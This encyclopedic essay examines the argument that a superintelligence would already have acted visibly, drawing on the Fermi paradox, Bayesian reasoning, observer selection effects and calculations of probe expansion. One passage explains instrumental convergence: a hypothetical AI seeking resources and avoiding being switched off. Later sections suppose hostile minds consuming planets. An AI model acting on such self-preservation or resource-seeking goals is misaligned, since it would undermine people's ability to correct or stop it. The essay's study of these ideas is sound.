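# The argument that a superintelligence would already have acted

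## What the argument says and where it came from

The argument that a superintelligence would already have acted is an inference from an absence. Its proponents hold that minds far more capable than human ones can exist, and that such a mind would do things on a scale nobody could overlook. They then point out that nobody has seen anything of the kind. The argument is a close relative of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humanity sees no trace of other civilizations in a galaxy that seems old enough and large enough to have produced many. Set out in steps, it runs:

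1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. One could have arisen within reach of us by now.
3. It would act.
4. We would notice.
5. We notice nothing.

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, including science, engineering and planning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word in 2014. According to *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, his definition covers writing novels and persuading people as well as chess and calculus. The definition leaves open whether such a mind would be conscious.

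"Within reach" means close enough and early enough that the mind's probes, or at least its light, could have arrived here by now. A quiet sky is no evidence about places whose light is still on its way. Bostrom, in *AI creation and the cosmic host*, thinks the universe may well be infinite or at least immense, in which case very advanced civilizations probably exist somewhere. The argument doesn't contradict this, because it shows at most that no such civilization is within reach.

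Nobody knows what a superintelligence would want, but the usual reason for expecting it to act is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. An agent whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paperclips would both do better with more energy and matter, and both would do worse if somebody switched them off. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued along these lines before Bostrom developed the idea. If they are right, one can predict that a superintelligence would gather resources even if its final goals are unknown.

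An expansive superintelligence, one that spreads and uses matter and energy on a scale visible from a distance, might build Dyson swarms. A Dyson swarm is a cloud of collectors around a star that captures much of its light and gives off the energy again as heat, so a distant observer would find the star too dim in visible light and too bright in the infrared. In *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, Crawford (2026) accepts that astronomers may need to look again at some objects they have taken for natural ones, but he doubts that such mistakes explain the Fermi paradox. If somebody had colonized the planets of the solar system long ago, perhaps including Earth, we could hardly have missed it.

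The fifth premise, the silence, is the observation that nobody has confirmed any action by a superintelligence, on Earth or in the sky. It does not contradict the other four, since a mind that could have arisen may not have. So either no superintelligence is within reach, or one is within reach but restrained, meaning that it could act visibly here but does not, by choice or because another power prevents it.

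The choice between absence and restraint fails at premise 4, because a mind that acts in ways people fail to recognize is neither absent nor restrained. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) allow for this when they group the answers to the Fermi paradox in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* Intelligence may be rare, it may spread too slowly to have reached us, or it may be all around us but invisible. In the last case, they separate beings who hide on purpose from beings who happen to take a form humans cannot detect. Only the first group is restrained. The two conclusions therefore exhaust the possibilities only for someone who already accepts that a superintelligence at work would be recognizable.

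### From Fermi's lunch to the Great Filter

The puzzle predates the name "Fermi paradox". *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (2013) credits the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky with first discovering it in 1933. Tsiolkovsky believed that space travel was possible and that other worlds had life, and he saw that such beings ought to have visited or given some sign. *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (Gray, 2016) reports that he gave two explanations. One was that "it is not yet time" for a visit, which makes restraint among the first answers to the puzzle, and the other was that human means are too weak to perceive the signs.

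The famous version of the argument comes from a lunch at Los Alamos in the summer of 1950, when the physicist Enrico Fermi suddenly asked three colleagues where everybody was. They laughed, and understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials. Most of what we know about the lunch comes from letters the three colleagues wrote in 1984, which Jones collected and printed in *Where Is Everybody?*. He dated the lunch to 1950 with the help of a *New Yorker* cartoon that one of them remembered, which showed little green men carrying off the city's trash cans.

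What Fermi meant is less certain. Herbert York recalled that he went on to estimate the chances of earthlike planets, life, humans and lasting technology, and concluded that we ought to have had visitors long ago and many times over. York thought Fermi then suggested that interstellar flight might be impossible or never worth the effort, or that technological civilizations do not last long enough to manage it. Gray concludes from the letters that Fermi doubted interstellar travel but never the existence of aliens, and that the name "Fermi paradox" lends his authority to other people's ideas. Gray has a point about the name, which he traces back only to 1977. But his reading relies on Fermi's closing remarks, which York told Jones he remembered much less clearly and that Jones should probably discount. York gave no such warning about the calculation, which already contains most of the later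 argument.

Hart (1975) was the first to publish that argument in full, in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*. He began with what he called Fact A: "There are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now." He thought scientists had overlooked this fact because it didn't come from an instrument, but that it needed an explanation like any other empirical fact. He argued that intelligent beings elsewhere in the Galaxy would eventually have colonized it, so their absence from Earth means they do not exist.

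Hart grouped the rival explanations into four classes and argued against each. One is that travel between stars is infeasible, which he answered with calculations of fuel and journey times. Another is that the aliens have not had time to arrive, but he estimated that crossing the Galaxy would take a tiny fraction of its age. A third is that they came and left, which doesn't explain why none of them stayed. The last class, which he called sociological, covers every case in which they could come but choose not to. His reply, which still has force, was that a motive for staying away has to hold for every civilization at every stage of its history. If the inhabitants of a planet of Vega preferred contemplation to travel, that might explain their absence in 600,000 BC, but they could have changed their minds a thousand years later, and their preference wouldn't explain why nobody came from Sirius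 or Altair.

Anyone who prefers the restrained conclusion has to meet this heavy demand. It would be easier to meet if a single power could hold back all the others and never changed its policy, because one decision would then replace thousands. Hart was writing about biological civilizations and had little reason to consider such a power, but a superintelligence is the obvious candidate.

Gray objects that Hart assumes interstellar travel is feasible, colonists would fill the Galaxy quickly, Earth would be among the worlds they took, and they would still be here many millions of years later. He adds that people two hundred years ago could have said "they are not here" about dinosaurs. Premises 2, 3 and 4 can fail if Hart's assumptions are wrong, whether or not the result is called a paradox.

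The astrophysicist and novelist David Brin introduced the word "silence" in *The Great Silence* (1983) as a name for the apparent absence of evidence for extraterrestrial civilizations. He wrote that spacefaring species "or their machine surrogates" should by reasonable calculation pervade the Galaxy. Brin set out to compare explanations rather than argue for one, but a passage of his that Science Frontiers reprinted gently expresses the restrained conclusion. It suggests that the silence might be that of a child's nursery, where adults speak softly so as not to disturb the infant's dreaming.

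The economist Robin Hanson supplied the other standard term in 1998. The Great Filter is whatever step or steps make it very unlikely that dead matter leads to a civilization that visibly spreads through space. Hanson reasoned that because we see no such civilization, there must be at least one step that almost nothing gets past, though we can't tell which from the sky alone. Humanity has already passed the Filter if it lies behind us, in the origin of life for example, but will probably fail at it if it lies ahead. Signs of life elsewhere would therefore be bad news, since every early step that turns out to be easy leaves more of the Filter for later. A strong enough Filter would also explain why no superintelligence has visibly acted, without assuming that any is holding back, because none would have come to exist.

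### Why artificial intelligence sharpens the question

Hart mentioned robots in only one sentence, as possible crew for ships full of frozen embryos. In 1980, the physicist Frank Tipler proposed sending only machines. Ornstein (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, explains that Tipler chose machines because they avoid the cost of supporting colonists and the fragility of colonists' bodies. Tipler's device was the self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds on arrival, so the sender has to build only the first few. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, points out that this makes expansion exponential and gives the shortest times for filling the Galaxy.

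*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) contrasts biological colonies with machines in detail. A biological colony has to carry life support, medicine, heavy shielding and a working society, and keep them all going for the whole voyage. A machine can be small and slow, it can lie dormant, and its makers can send so many that losing most of them does not matter. Ivliev thinks it does not need to copy itself perfectly either, since local repair, scavenged parts and the occasional launch from an established base would be enough. He finds the first hints of such an industry in current business plans, including the orbital data-centre satellite that SpaceX unveiled in June 2026 ahead of a filing for up to a million of them, though he treats these plans as ambitions, not engineering results.

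Each of these advantages removes a possible explanation for the silence. The length of the voyage is a good reason for an organism to stay at home but a poor one for a machine that can wait. Gray doubts that Tipler's probes would be reliable, since they would have to follow orders for hundreds of millions of years without deviating or evolving. This objection is weaker than it may seem, because probes that drifted from their instructions might still spread, and a superintelligence would be better able than anyone else to design probes that did not drift.

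AI also means that an explanation must account for missing machines as well as missing civilizations. Ivliev cites a proposal by the astronomer Michael Garrett that AI is itself the Great Filter, ending civilizations before they have settled securely on other planets. That would explain the missing civilizations but not the missing machines, unless the machines perish with their makers or have no inclination to travel. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026), which attributes the end of civilizations to falling birth rates, has the same difficulty and restates the paradox as the question of why we do not see machines and AIs colonizing the galaxy. Its answer is that machines never become conscious, since otherwise we would see them doing so. This does not follow, because Tipler's scheme requires a probe to be competent enough to mine an asteroid and build a copy of itself, but does not require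 it to be conscious.

### The friendly superintelligence that grants every request

The arguments so far concern minds that want resources, but a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, starts with a kind mind and reaches a similar conclusion. *Does the universe contain a friendly artificial superintelligence?* defines such a superintelligence as a computer system that meets three conditions. It can reason and solve problems. It helps human progress, cannot harm anybody and does not allow anybody to come to harm. It is also so much more intelligent than any human that it has, by itself, developed molecular nanotechnology, which builds things molecule by molecule. The poster thinks this makes it omnipotent for practical purposes.

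The poster imagines that an alien civilization has built a friendly superintelligence. Sooner or later, a member of that civilization asks it for omnipotence. Because the machine is friendly by definition, it agrees, and it makes sure that the new omnipotent being is also unable to do harm or allow it. That being then grants omnipotence to anyone who asks. Before long, such beings leave their solar system, meet other intelligent species and make them omnipotent too, until every intelligent being in the universe is omnipotent. Humans are not omnipotent, so the poster concludes that no friendly superintelligence exists anywhere in the universe.

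The obvious objection is that a wise and friendly machine might refuse a request for omnipotence, knowing it would be bad for the person who asked. The poster rejects this in a footnote because the absence of omnipotent beings would then count as evidence for such a machine, and their presence as evidence against it, which the poster finds absurd. Readers disputed that step, and one also raised the speed of light, a limit the poster admitted to having forgotten.

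The poster then uses the argument against the hypothesis that our universe is a computer simulation. Bostrom had argued that if even one civilization reaches a "posthuman" stage and takes an interest in simulating its ancestors, we are very probably living in such a simulation. But a civilization able to do that, the poster reasons, could also build a friendly superintelligence. If someone asked that machine for omnipotence, the way to grant it that uses the fewest resources would be to simulate a copy of the person's universe in which their double is omnipotent. Each further request produces another simulation with one more omnipotent inhabitant. The machine switches off any simulation in which those beings lack their powers, because keeping it running would leave a request ungranted. Every simulated universe therefore ends up containing only omnipotent beings. Our universe has no omnipotent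 beings, so the poster concludes that it is not a simulation.

The second argument contradicts its own definitions, because a machine that cannot harm anybody could hardly switch off universes full of people. The first argument also fails if kindness sometimes means saying no, and it applies to the whole universe only if distance is ignored. Part of the reasoning still holds, and it does not require omnipotence. The definition already includes a machine that "does not allow anybody to come to any kind of harm". People come to harm every day, so no mind that fits that description and has the power to act on it exists within reach of us.

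A commenter on another LessWrong post, *The Alpha Omega Theorem*, drew the inference more carefully. The post tries to persuade future AIs to behave well by suggesting that an older and stronger benevolent superintelligence may already dominate the universe. The commenter replied that we see no signs of action from any superintelligence, so either none dominates our region of the galaxy or the one that does is "at best willfully indifferent to us". If none does, we have no evidence about the values of any that dominates elsewhere. If one does, the lack of visible action rules out only a wish to harm humans, and we might simply live at the edge of its territory, where it has not yet collected anything.

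This is the same fork, with a shaky claim about character added to the second branch. "At best indifferent" denies that the mind could be kind, but a kind mind that thought interference would do damage would look the same to us. The post's author made roughly this reply, suggesting that present conditions might be a necessary evil. Few people on the forum seem to have taken the second branch seriously. *Living in the shadow of superintelligence* asked what the possibilities were that we already live in some superintelligence's domain, what the probabilities were, and how they should affect our choices. One commenter replied, "Endless, negligible, and not at all."

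### Three versions of the argument

The absence of any visible action by a superintelligence is stronger evidence against some kinds of superintelligence than against others. The argument has three versions, each of which needs different evidence.

The first concerns an expansive mind that is indifferent to humanity and wants matter and energy for its own purposes. Hart's and Tipler's reasoning applies to it almost unchanged. We should be able to see its works through telescopes, and if it had reached the solar system, it would probably have used the planets, with or without us.

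The second version concerns a benevolent superintelligence, which cares about the welfare of other minds, including humans. Older forum posts call it "friendly". Baum and colleagues expect contact with a much stronger party to go as that party wishes, and they distinguish selfish civilizations from universalist ones, which give equal weight to everyone's interests, regardless of civilization. A universalist superintelligence would have a reason to come here that an indifferent one lacks, because it could improve the lives of creatures here. It might never build a Dyson swarm, but it would be expected to help, and the suffering in hospitals and on battlefields is evidence that no such help has come. This version also requires a stricter sense of "within reach". Light from a distant star could reveal an expansive superintelligence, but a benevolent one must be able to get something here, if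 only a message, to relieve anyone's suffering.

The third concerns a mind built on Earth. Neither distance nor the Filter's early steps can explain why no one has seen such a mind, because life and intelligence did arise here. It could be very young, perhaps only months old, so it might not have had time to do anything large. Telescope observations are irrelevant, and the places to look for it are laboratories, data centres and computer networks.

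## What silence can show, by the rules of probability

How strongly the silence counts against a superintelligence depends on how likely silence would be if it existed. Bayes' rule shows how to calculate this. Each hypothesis has a prior, which is its probability before considering the evidence, and a likelihood, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. We multiply the two for every rival hypothesis, then divide each product by the sum of them all. The result is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

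### Three hypotheses and one observation

Suppose there are only three possibilities: no superintelligence is within reach (a prior of 60 percent), an expansive one is (30 percent), or a restrained one is (10 percent). Nobody has good grounds for these exact figures, but they show how the rule works. Silence is certain if no superintelligence is within reach or if a restrained one is. Assume for now that silence is impossible if an expansive one is within reach.

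| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of silence | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None within reach | 60% | 100% | 0.60 | about 86% |
| Expansive | 30% | 0% | 0.00 | 0% |
| Restrained | 10% | 100% | 0.10 | about 14% |

The products add up to 0.70, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The probability of an expansive mind falls to zero, but the odds of "none" against "restrained" stay at 6 to 1, as they were before anyone looked at the sky.

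Restraint rose from 10 to 14 percent only because a rival explanation dropped out, and "none" rose in the same proportion, so the rise is not a sign that somebody is holding back. Someone who began by thinking restraint as likely as absence would still think so after a thousand years of silence. Choosing between the two requires other grounds, such as how rarely life produces technology, or whether a powerful mind would have any motive to stay quiet. Hart's demand that such a motive hold for every civilization at every stage of its history is a reason to give restraint a low prior, and the strength of that reason does not depend on the silence.

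The zero in the table is too strong. If silence had a 5 percent chance even with an expansive mind within reach, the posteriors would be about 84, 2 and 14 percent, which is little different, though a much higher chance would shift them substantially. *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011) points out that the absence of signs of extraterrestrial life needs a special explanation only if we are "reasonably competent cosmic observers". It gives the example of inhabitants of a planet inside a dense nebula, who can observe the universe only in a narrow band of frequencies. They might see nothing even if the galaxy were full of activity. For them, silence would be about equally likely on all three hypotheses, and the posteriors would stay near 60, 30 and 10 percent.

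So the calculation is only as reliable as the likelihoods that go into it. Physics and astronomy can address those for an expansive mind, but the likelihoods for a kind mind are harder to settle because they depend on what such a mind would do.

### Whether a refusal can turn silence into support

*Does the universe contain a friendly artificial superintelligence?* tried to avoid this difficulty in its footnote by ruling out a friendly machine that refuses requests. The poster reasoned that otherwise the absence of omnipotent beings would be evidence for the machine and their presence would be evidence against it.

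The argument is right that if an observation would raise the probability of a hypothesis, failing to make that observation must lower it, and vice versa. Its mistake comes earlier, in treating the absence of omnipotent beings as evidence for a refusing machine over no machine at all. That absence would have to be more likely with the machine than without it. But if there is no machine, nobody becomes omnipotent, so the absence is already certain and a refusing machine cannot make it more likely.

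The absence of omnipotent beings is evidence for a machine that refuses requests over one that grants them all, and their arrival would be evidence for the opposite. Neither inference is absurd. The puzzle arises because the footnote uses the same name for friendly machines in general and for those that refuse requests.

A commenter disagreed and stated the correct rule. Near-omnipotent beings would be evidence for a superintelligence because they are more likely to exist if there is a superintelligence than if there isn't. This doesn't mean they are likely if there is one.

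Suppose the prior probability that a benevolent superintelligence exists within reach is 50 percent, and that it would show itself with probability 0.1 if it existed. Silence then has a probability of 0.9 if it exists and 1 if it doesn't. Multiplying each by its 50 percent prior gives 0.45 and 0.50, so after silence the probability that it exists is 0.45 divided by 0.95, or about 47 percent, a drop of less than three points. If it had shown itself, the probability would instead have risen to 100 percent, since in this example nothing else could produce the same sight. Beforehand, there was a 5 percent chance of rising to 100 and a 95 percent chance of falling to about 47, which averages out to the original 50.

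Silence is evidence against the existence of a benevolent mind, and it is stronger evidence the more likely such a mind would be to reveal itself. If the prior probability that one exists is 50 percent, silence lowers it to about 33 percent when the mind would have a 50 percent chance of revealing itself, about 9 percent when that chance is 90 percent, and about 1 percent when it is 99 percent.

Another commenter agreed that a friendly machine would not make anyone omnipotent, but added that its effects "would definitely be noticeable". This is a better way to put the case, because a machine that refused to make people omnipotent might still cure a disease or send a warning. The argument depends on how likely a friendly machine would be to give any recognizable help. People who believe it would have hidden reasons for holding back need to argue that this chance is low, not just that such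 reasons are conceivable.

### The observer selection effect

So far we have assumed that somebody would be around to see the evidence whichever hypothesis was true. That assumption fails if the superintelligence is hostile, because if one had reached Earth a billion years ago and taken the planet apart, nobody would be here to record it. This is an example of an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because we can only make observations compatible with our being here to make them.

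*Apocalypse Now?* (Simpson, 2016) applies this to self-replicating probes. Such a probe might pass through the solar system and leave nothing to find. It might stay without interfering, in which case we would probably miss it if it were less than a few kilometres across. Or it might stay and consume whatever it found. Simpson argues that we could never see this last kind at home, even though it should be the easiest to notice, because no primitive species could evolve on a planet controlled by such a machine and then win back its resources. All observers therefore find themselves on untouched planets, just as water-based life always finds itself on planets with water. In his view, we can't infer anything from one untouched planet about how common the "invaded" ones are.

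Simpson treats the existence of observers as given before he works out the likelihoods in Bayes' rule. If someone is here to look, Earth is certain to be untouched whether hostile minds are rare or everywhere. The two likelihoods are equal, so the odds don't change. If he is right, the 30 percent in the table should not fall to zero just because Earth has survived, and only signs from farther away could lower it.

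Philosophers have argued for decades about whether it is legitimate to take our existence for granted like this. They have mostly used a story about an execution.

### Leslie's firing squad and its critics

The philosopher John Leslie imagines a prisoner facing a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, who all fire and all miss. The prisoner has good reason to suspect that they agreed to spare him, because fifty misses are quite likely if they did and extremely unlikely if they were trying to hit him. Leslie thinks it would be foolish for the prisoner to dismiss the misses just because he would not be alive to wonder about them if he had been hit.

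Leslie was challenging a common reply to the puzzle of fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, a chapter by Bostrom, describes fine-tuning as the supposed fact that intelligent life could not have existed if certain physical constants had been very slightly different. If the early universe had expanded a little faster, for instance, no galaxies would have formed, only hydrogen gas that kept getting thinner. The reply is that nobody could have observed a universe without observers, so the fact that ours permits them needs no explanation. The prisoner's story suggests that this fact may still need one.

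Critics answer that the prisoner can only ever find that he has survived, so once we allow for this, his finding is equally likely whatever the marksmen intended. *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation* lists the philosophers Neil Manson and Elliott Sober among those who raise observation bias against arguments from fine-tuning, and argues that the objection fails. A forum post, *Leslie's Firing Squad Can't Save the Fine-Tuning Argument*, also rejects Leslie's conclusion about fine-tuning, but for a different reason. It rejects the notion of observation selection effects altogether and reasons strictly from the first person.

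The same dispute arises in a more practical form in the study of natural disasters. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that past frequencies lead us to underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would have prevented our existence. The "shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could observe because they contain no observers. Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the shadow makes no difference to these estimates, and his reasoning applies almost unchanged to hostile superintelligences.

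Thomas starts with a familiar comparison. Sarah fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only big fish. She learns nothing about small ones, because her net could not have held them. We seem to be in the same position with regard to fatal catastrophes. But suppose Sarah knows that somebody carefully designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. Then the big holes are strong evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she still could not have caught one. She has to consider all her evidence, including how the net was designed. For us, the corresponding evidence is that observers exist on Earth at all, which is more likely if fatal events are rare.

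He then imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, where a supervolcano may erupt before each generation and any eruption may end all life. Jack wants to know how often eruptions happen. Jill has studied Earth's history but lives on Mars, where there is no such danger. Her existence never depended on Earth's luck, so her evidence is not subject to a selection effect. When she sees that Earth has lasted many generations without a fatal eruption, she rightly concludes that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything about Earth's history that Jill knows. They differ only in knowing which of the two people they are, and that knowledge doesn't make any particular rate of eruptions more likely. So Jack should conclude what Jill concludes.

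Thomas also explains why, in an example from the earlier paper, the true rate of eruptions is 5.5 times what survivors see. Ćirković and colleagues considered an eruption with a 50 percent chance of occurring in each period and a 10 percent chance of sparing humanity if it occurs. Survivors would typically find eruptions in only about one period in eleven. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the high rate, and a survivor also has to ask how probable that rate was to begin with. Over forty periods, humanity would survive a 50 percent rate about once in 24 billion tries, and a rate of one in eleven about once in thirty. According to Thomas, long survival is such strong evidence against the high rate that the survivor should end up believing roughly the frequency in the record.

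The volcano example also works with a hostile superintelligence whose arrival always ends life. Life on Earth has lasted nearly four billion years, or about forty periods of a hundred million years. If the chance of an arrival in each period were 10 percent, life would have had about a 1.5 percent chance of lasting this long. With a 0.1 percent chance per period, life would have had about a 96 percent chance. By Thomas's reasoning, our survival favours the lower rate by about 65 to 1, but by Simpson's it favours neither rate.

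Thomas seems to be right about Jack and Jill, since it would be odd if Jack had to disagree with Jill about Earth's volcanoes after they had compared notes and found no relevant difference. But Jill's planet was picked in advance in the story, and it is less clear that ours was. Another of Thomas's examples shows why this matters. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing from finding that none of them died young of a heart attack, but one who picks ten young people at random and sees them all reach 100 learns a good deal. If hostile minds have emptied 99 percent of a billion planets, the inhabitants of the rest will still see an untouched planet. Whether we resemble the centenarians or the young people depends on disputed rules for reasoning about one's place among observers. In the example above, the evidence from an untouched Earth could therefore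 have any strength from none to 65 to 1.

Leslie's prisoner has an easier case than we do in one respect, because he was alive before the shots. Humans have been around for hostile visitors to attack for only about 200,000 years, or one part in 20,000 of the time that life has existed on Earth.

### Evidence that leaves its observers alive

A hostile mind a thousand light years away can't stop us from seeing what it has done there, at least for a while. If it wraps stars in collectors, the change in their light will reach Earth whether or not anyone here is in danger. We could have seen such a change, so an empty sky counts as evidence in the ordinary way. Simpson accepts this for radio, since his argument about invaded planets doesn't rule out signals from a distance. He thinks we should not have expected to detect a signal yet, because technological civilizations are probably few and the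 nearest one very far away. That is a claim about how likely silence is, and better instruments can test it.

The faster a superintelligence expands, the less we can infer from an empty sky. If one starts a thousand light years away and expands at half the speed of light, it arrives a thousand years after the first light from its works, which leaves plenty of time to notice it. At 99 percent of the speed of light, it arrives only about ten years after that light. Faster expansion therefore leaves fewer observers who can see a superintelligence coming but have not yet met it, so the selection effect applies again.

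*Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) finds a substantial probability that we can see no expanding civilizations, however good our techniques are, even if advanced life is well on its way to filling the universe. Any we did see would most likely be billions of light years away, because nearer ones would generally have reached us by now. We would have a better chance of seeing one if humanity arrived unusually late, but according to the paper, existing searches have probably ruled out that case for slow expansion, provided they were thorough enough. The near-zero likelihood in the table is therefore reasonable for slow expansion nearby, but much too low for fast expansion across the universe.

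A benevolent superintelligence doesn't raise this problem, because people would survive its arrival and could report it. Imagine a hundred planets on which intelligent life would evolve if left alone. Hostile minds strip 30 of them before it evolves, benevolent minds reach another 30 and openly help, and nobody reaches the other 40. Seventy planets have inhabitants, and on 30 of those the inhabitants know they have been helped. Without the hostile minds, another 30 planets would have inhabitants, who would see nothing, just like the people on the first 40. If we remove the benevolent minds instead, people on 30 inhabited planets no longer see the help they would have had.

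Finding no helper is therefore a fair test of open benevolence, but finding no destroyer is not a fair test of hostility, because a hostile mind could leave no one to notice it. A benevolent mind would have to choose to stay hidden. Jack and Jill would make the same observation, and the test doesn't depend on settling the firing squad dispute. Its weak point, as in the friendly-superintelligence thread, is the uncertainty about how likely a benevolent mind would be to help openly.

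### Minds that hide perfectly

Some answers to the Fermi paradox assume that extraterrestrials choose to stay hidden. *Aliens on Earth. Are reports of close encounters correct?* (2012) mentions the possibility that visitors are already in the solar system, watching from a distance and hiding very effectively. The silence is consistent with this possibility. The paper goes on to assume that extraterrestrials have discovered Earth and looks for ways to reconcile this with the paradox.

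Fitting every observation is a weakness in the hypothesis that a superintelligence is hiding perfectly, though it can look like a strength. If a mind hides perfectly, every observation is exactly as likely with the mind as it would be in the same world without it. This is true of a quiet sky, and also of a sky full of Dyson swarms, since somebody else might have built them. No observation can therefore move the odds that the mind exists from where the prior put them. The prior should be low, because the hypothesis requires a superintelligence to exist within reach, to want concealment and never to slip.

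Silence can, however, be evidence against the hypothesis that a superintelligence is hiding well but imperfectly. If its probes gave off a little heat, or if it sometimes stepped in to prevent a disaster, we could estimate how often we should have noticed. Seeing nothing would then make the hypothesis less probable, and detecting the heat would make it more probable.

Someone who expected a benevolent superintelligence to reveal itself cannot remain as confident that it exists after silence by saying that it must be hiding. Suppose they start with a 50 percent probability that one exists, made up of 45 percent for the kind that would certainly reveal itself and 5 percent for the kind that hides perfectly. Silence rules out the first kind, leaving 5 percent for a hidden superintelligence and 50 percent for none. The probability that a benevolent superintelligence exists is then 5/55, or about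 9 percent.

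## Physical calculations of how far and how fast a superintelligence could spread

Whether an expansive superintelligence could have reached us by now depends partly on how fast its probes can travel and how much energy it takes to launch and stop them. The absence of any sign of one is evidence about millions of galaxies if probes can cross between galaxies, but only about our immediate neighbourhood if they can cross no more than a few light years.

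### Crossing the Galaxy

Hart calculated how long it would take to spread through the Galaxy by supposing that humans set out first, sending expeditions at a tenth of the speed of light to the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light years. Each colony later sends expeditions of its own. If nobody pauses between trips, the frontier passes through most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. If each colony waits about as long as a voyage lasts, the time roughly doubles.

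Hart also checked how much fuel the ship would need. At that speed, its kinetic energy is equivalent to about 0.5 percent of its mass, by E = mc². Fusing hydrogen into helium releases 0.7 percent of the fuel's mass as energy, and Hart assumed that a third of this would go into moving the ship. Reaching full speed then takes a little over two tonnes of hydrogen for each tonne of ship. But the ship must also carry and accelerate its braking fuel, so it has to set out with about nine tonnes of fuel for each tonne of ship.

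In a passage quoted on Quotewise, Tipler assumed far slower probes, travelling at 3 × 10⁻⁴ of light speed, or about 90 kilometres per second. They would take between 10,000 and 100,000 years to reach the nearest stars and would have to repair themselves on the way. He still thought such machines could fill the Galaxy within 300 million years, according to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026).

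Later accounts often confuse the two estimates. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019), for example, credits both Hart and Tipler with about 650,000 years. The difference affects Hart's argument against one explanation, that nobody has had time to get here. He divided the Galaxy's ten billion years into 5,000 units of two million years, and thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if the first spacefaring species took 5,000 units to appear and we followed within one. With Tipler's 300 million years as the unit, the Galaxy is only about 33 units old, so the coincidence would be much less remarkable.

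### From Mercury to other galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) extend the calculation beyond the Galaxy. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that a machine can perform any task a person can. These assumptions imply that artificial intelligence and self-replicating machines will be possible. They then ask what known physics would allow such machines to do.

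The project needs a great deal of energy, so it begins by taking Mercury apart, starting with a square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. A tenth of the power launches material into space, and the rest is used to process the material or is lost as waste. Half the material is suitable for new solar collectors, which take five years to make and put into orbit around the Sun. These beam power back to Mercury, so the next batch is larger. The growth is exponential, and Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years. Overcoming the planet's own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun gives off in about 80 minutes.

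Half of Mercury's mass would be enough to build a Dyson swarm, a large set of mirrors orbiting the Sun to collect its energy. Spread over a sphere with the radius of Mercury's orbit, that mass would make an iron sheet half a millimetre thick, which is much thicker than a mirror needs to be.

The swarm powers fixed launchers, such as coilguns, which accelerate a load with magnetic coils. A probe therefore needs to carry fuel only for stopping. The replicator, the part that copies itself, weighs 30 grams. The authors defend this figure by pointing out that an acorn weighing one gram can grow into an oak. In case the figure is too optimistic, they repeat the calculation for a 500-tonne replicator based on a 1980 design.

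| Braking rocket | Speed, as a share of light speed | Mass at launch | Galaxies a launch from here could reach | Time to collect the launch energy | Galaxies that could have reached us by launching 2 billion years ago | The same, 5 billion years ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 2.6 million | 77 million |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 9.6 million | 245 million |
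| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 16.7 million | 388 million |

The times assume that the swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into useful power and that the launchers waste half of it. Each is the time needed to launch at least two probes for every galaxy. The paper takes its title from the fusion case. With the 500-tonne replicator, the times rise to roughly 900 to 11,000 years, still very short on a cosmic scale.

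The last two columns, which come from running the same equations backwards, are the ones that matter for explaining the silence. Armstrong and Sandberg cite an estimate that three quarters of the Milky Way's stars that could have planets with complex life are older than the Sun, so a head start of billions of years is plausible. If the silence is explained by the rarity of intelligence, then intelligence must be rare across millions of galaxies, not just in ours.

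The scheme requires only that one group with the means wants to carry it out, and that the civilization survives the few decades between acquiring the technology and launching the probes. The probes would keep going even if the civilization collapsed the following year.

Armstrong and Sandberg name rocket efficiency and dust as the weakest parts of the design. By the rocket equation, if the fission rocket got half the energy they assume from its fuel, the probe's mass would rise from about 31 tonnes to more than 9,000. The launch would then use about six days of the Dyson swarm's power instead of half an hour, but the civilization could still easily supply the energy.

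Dust is a more serious problem. At 99 percent of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. "Eternity in Six Hours" calculates that about 31 probes must be sent to each of the most distant galaxies for one to arrive, and rounds this up to 40. But the number grows exponentially with the density of the dust, so ten times as much dust would raise 31 to its tenth power, or hundreds of trillions of probes per galaxy.

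The calculation also assumes that a probe can fold to a cross-section of one square centimetre while it coasts. A 15-tonne fusion probe that narrow would be about 13 kilometres long even if it were as dense as lead. A wider probe would need shielding. The paper mentions a disposable shield flying ahead of the probe but does not work out a design.

### Models in which the spread stops or leaves gaps

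Other researchers accept that ships can travel between stars but doubt that the spread would be complete. Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox*, developed a model he had presented in 1993. He assumes that direct colonization has a maximum distance, and that messages between stars take so long that each colony soon develops its own culture. Each colony then has a probability P of becoming a colonizing civilization, and otherwise it never sends anyone out.

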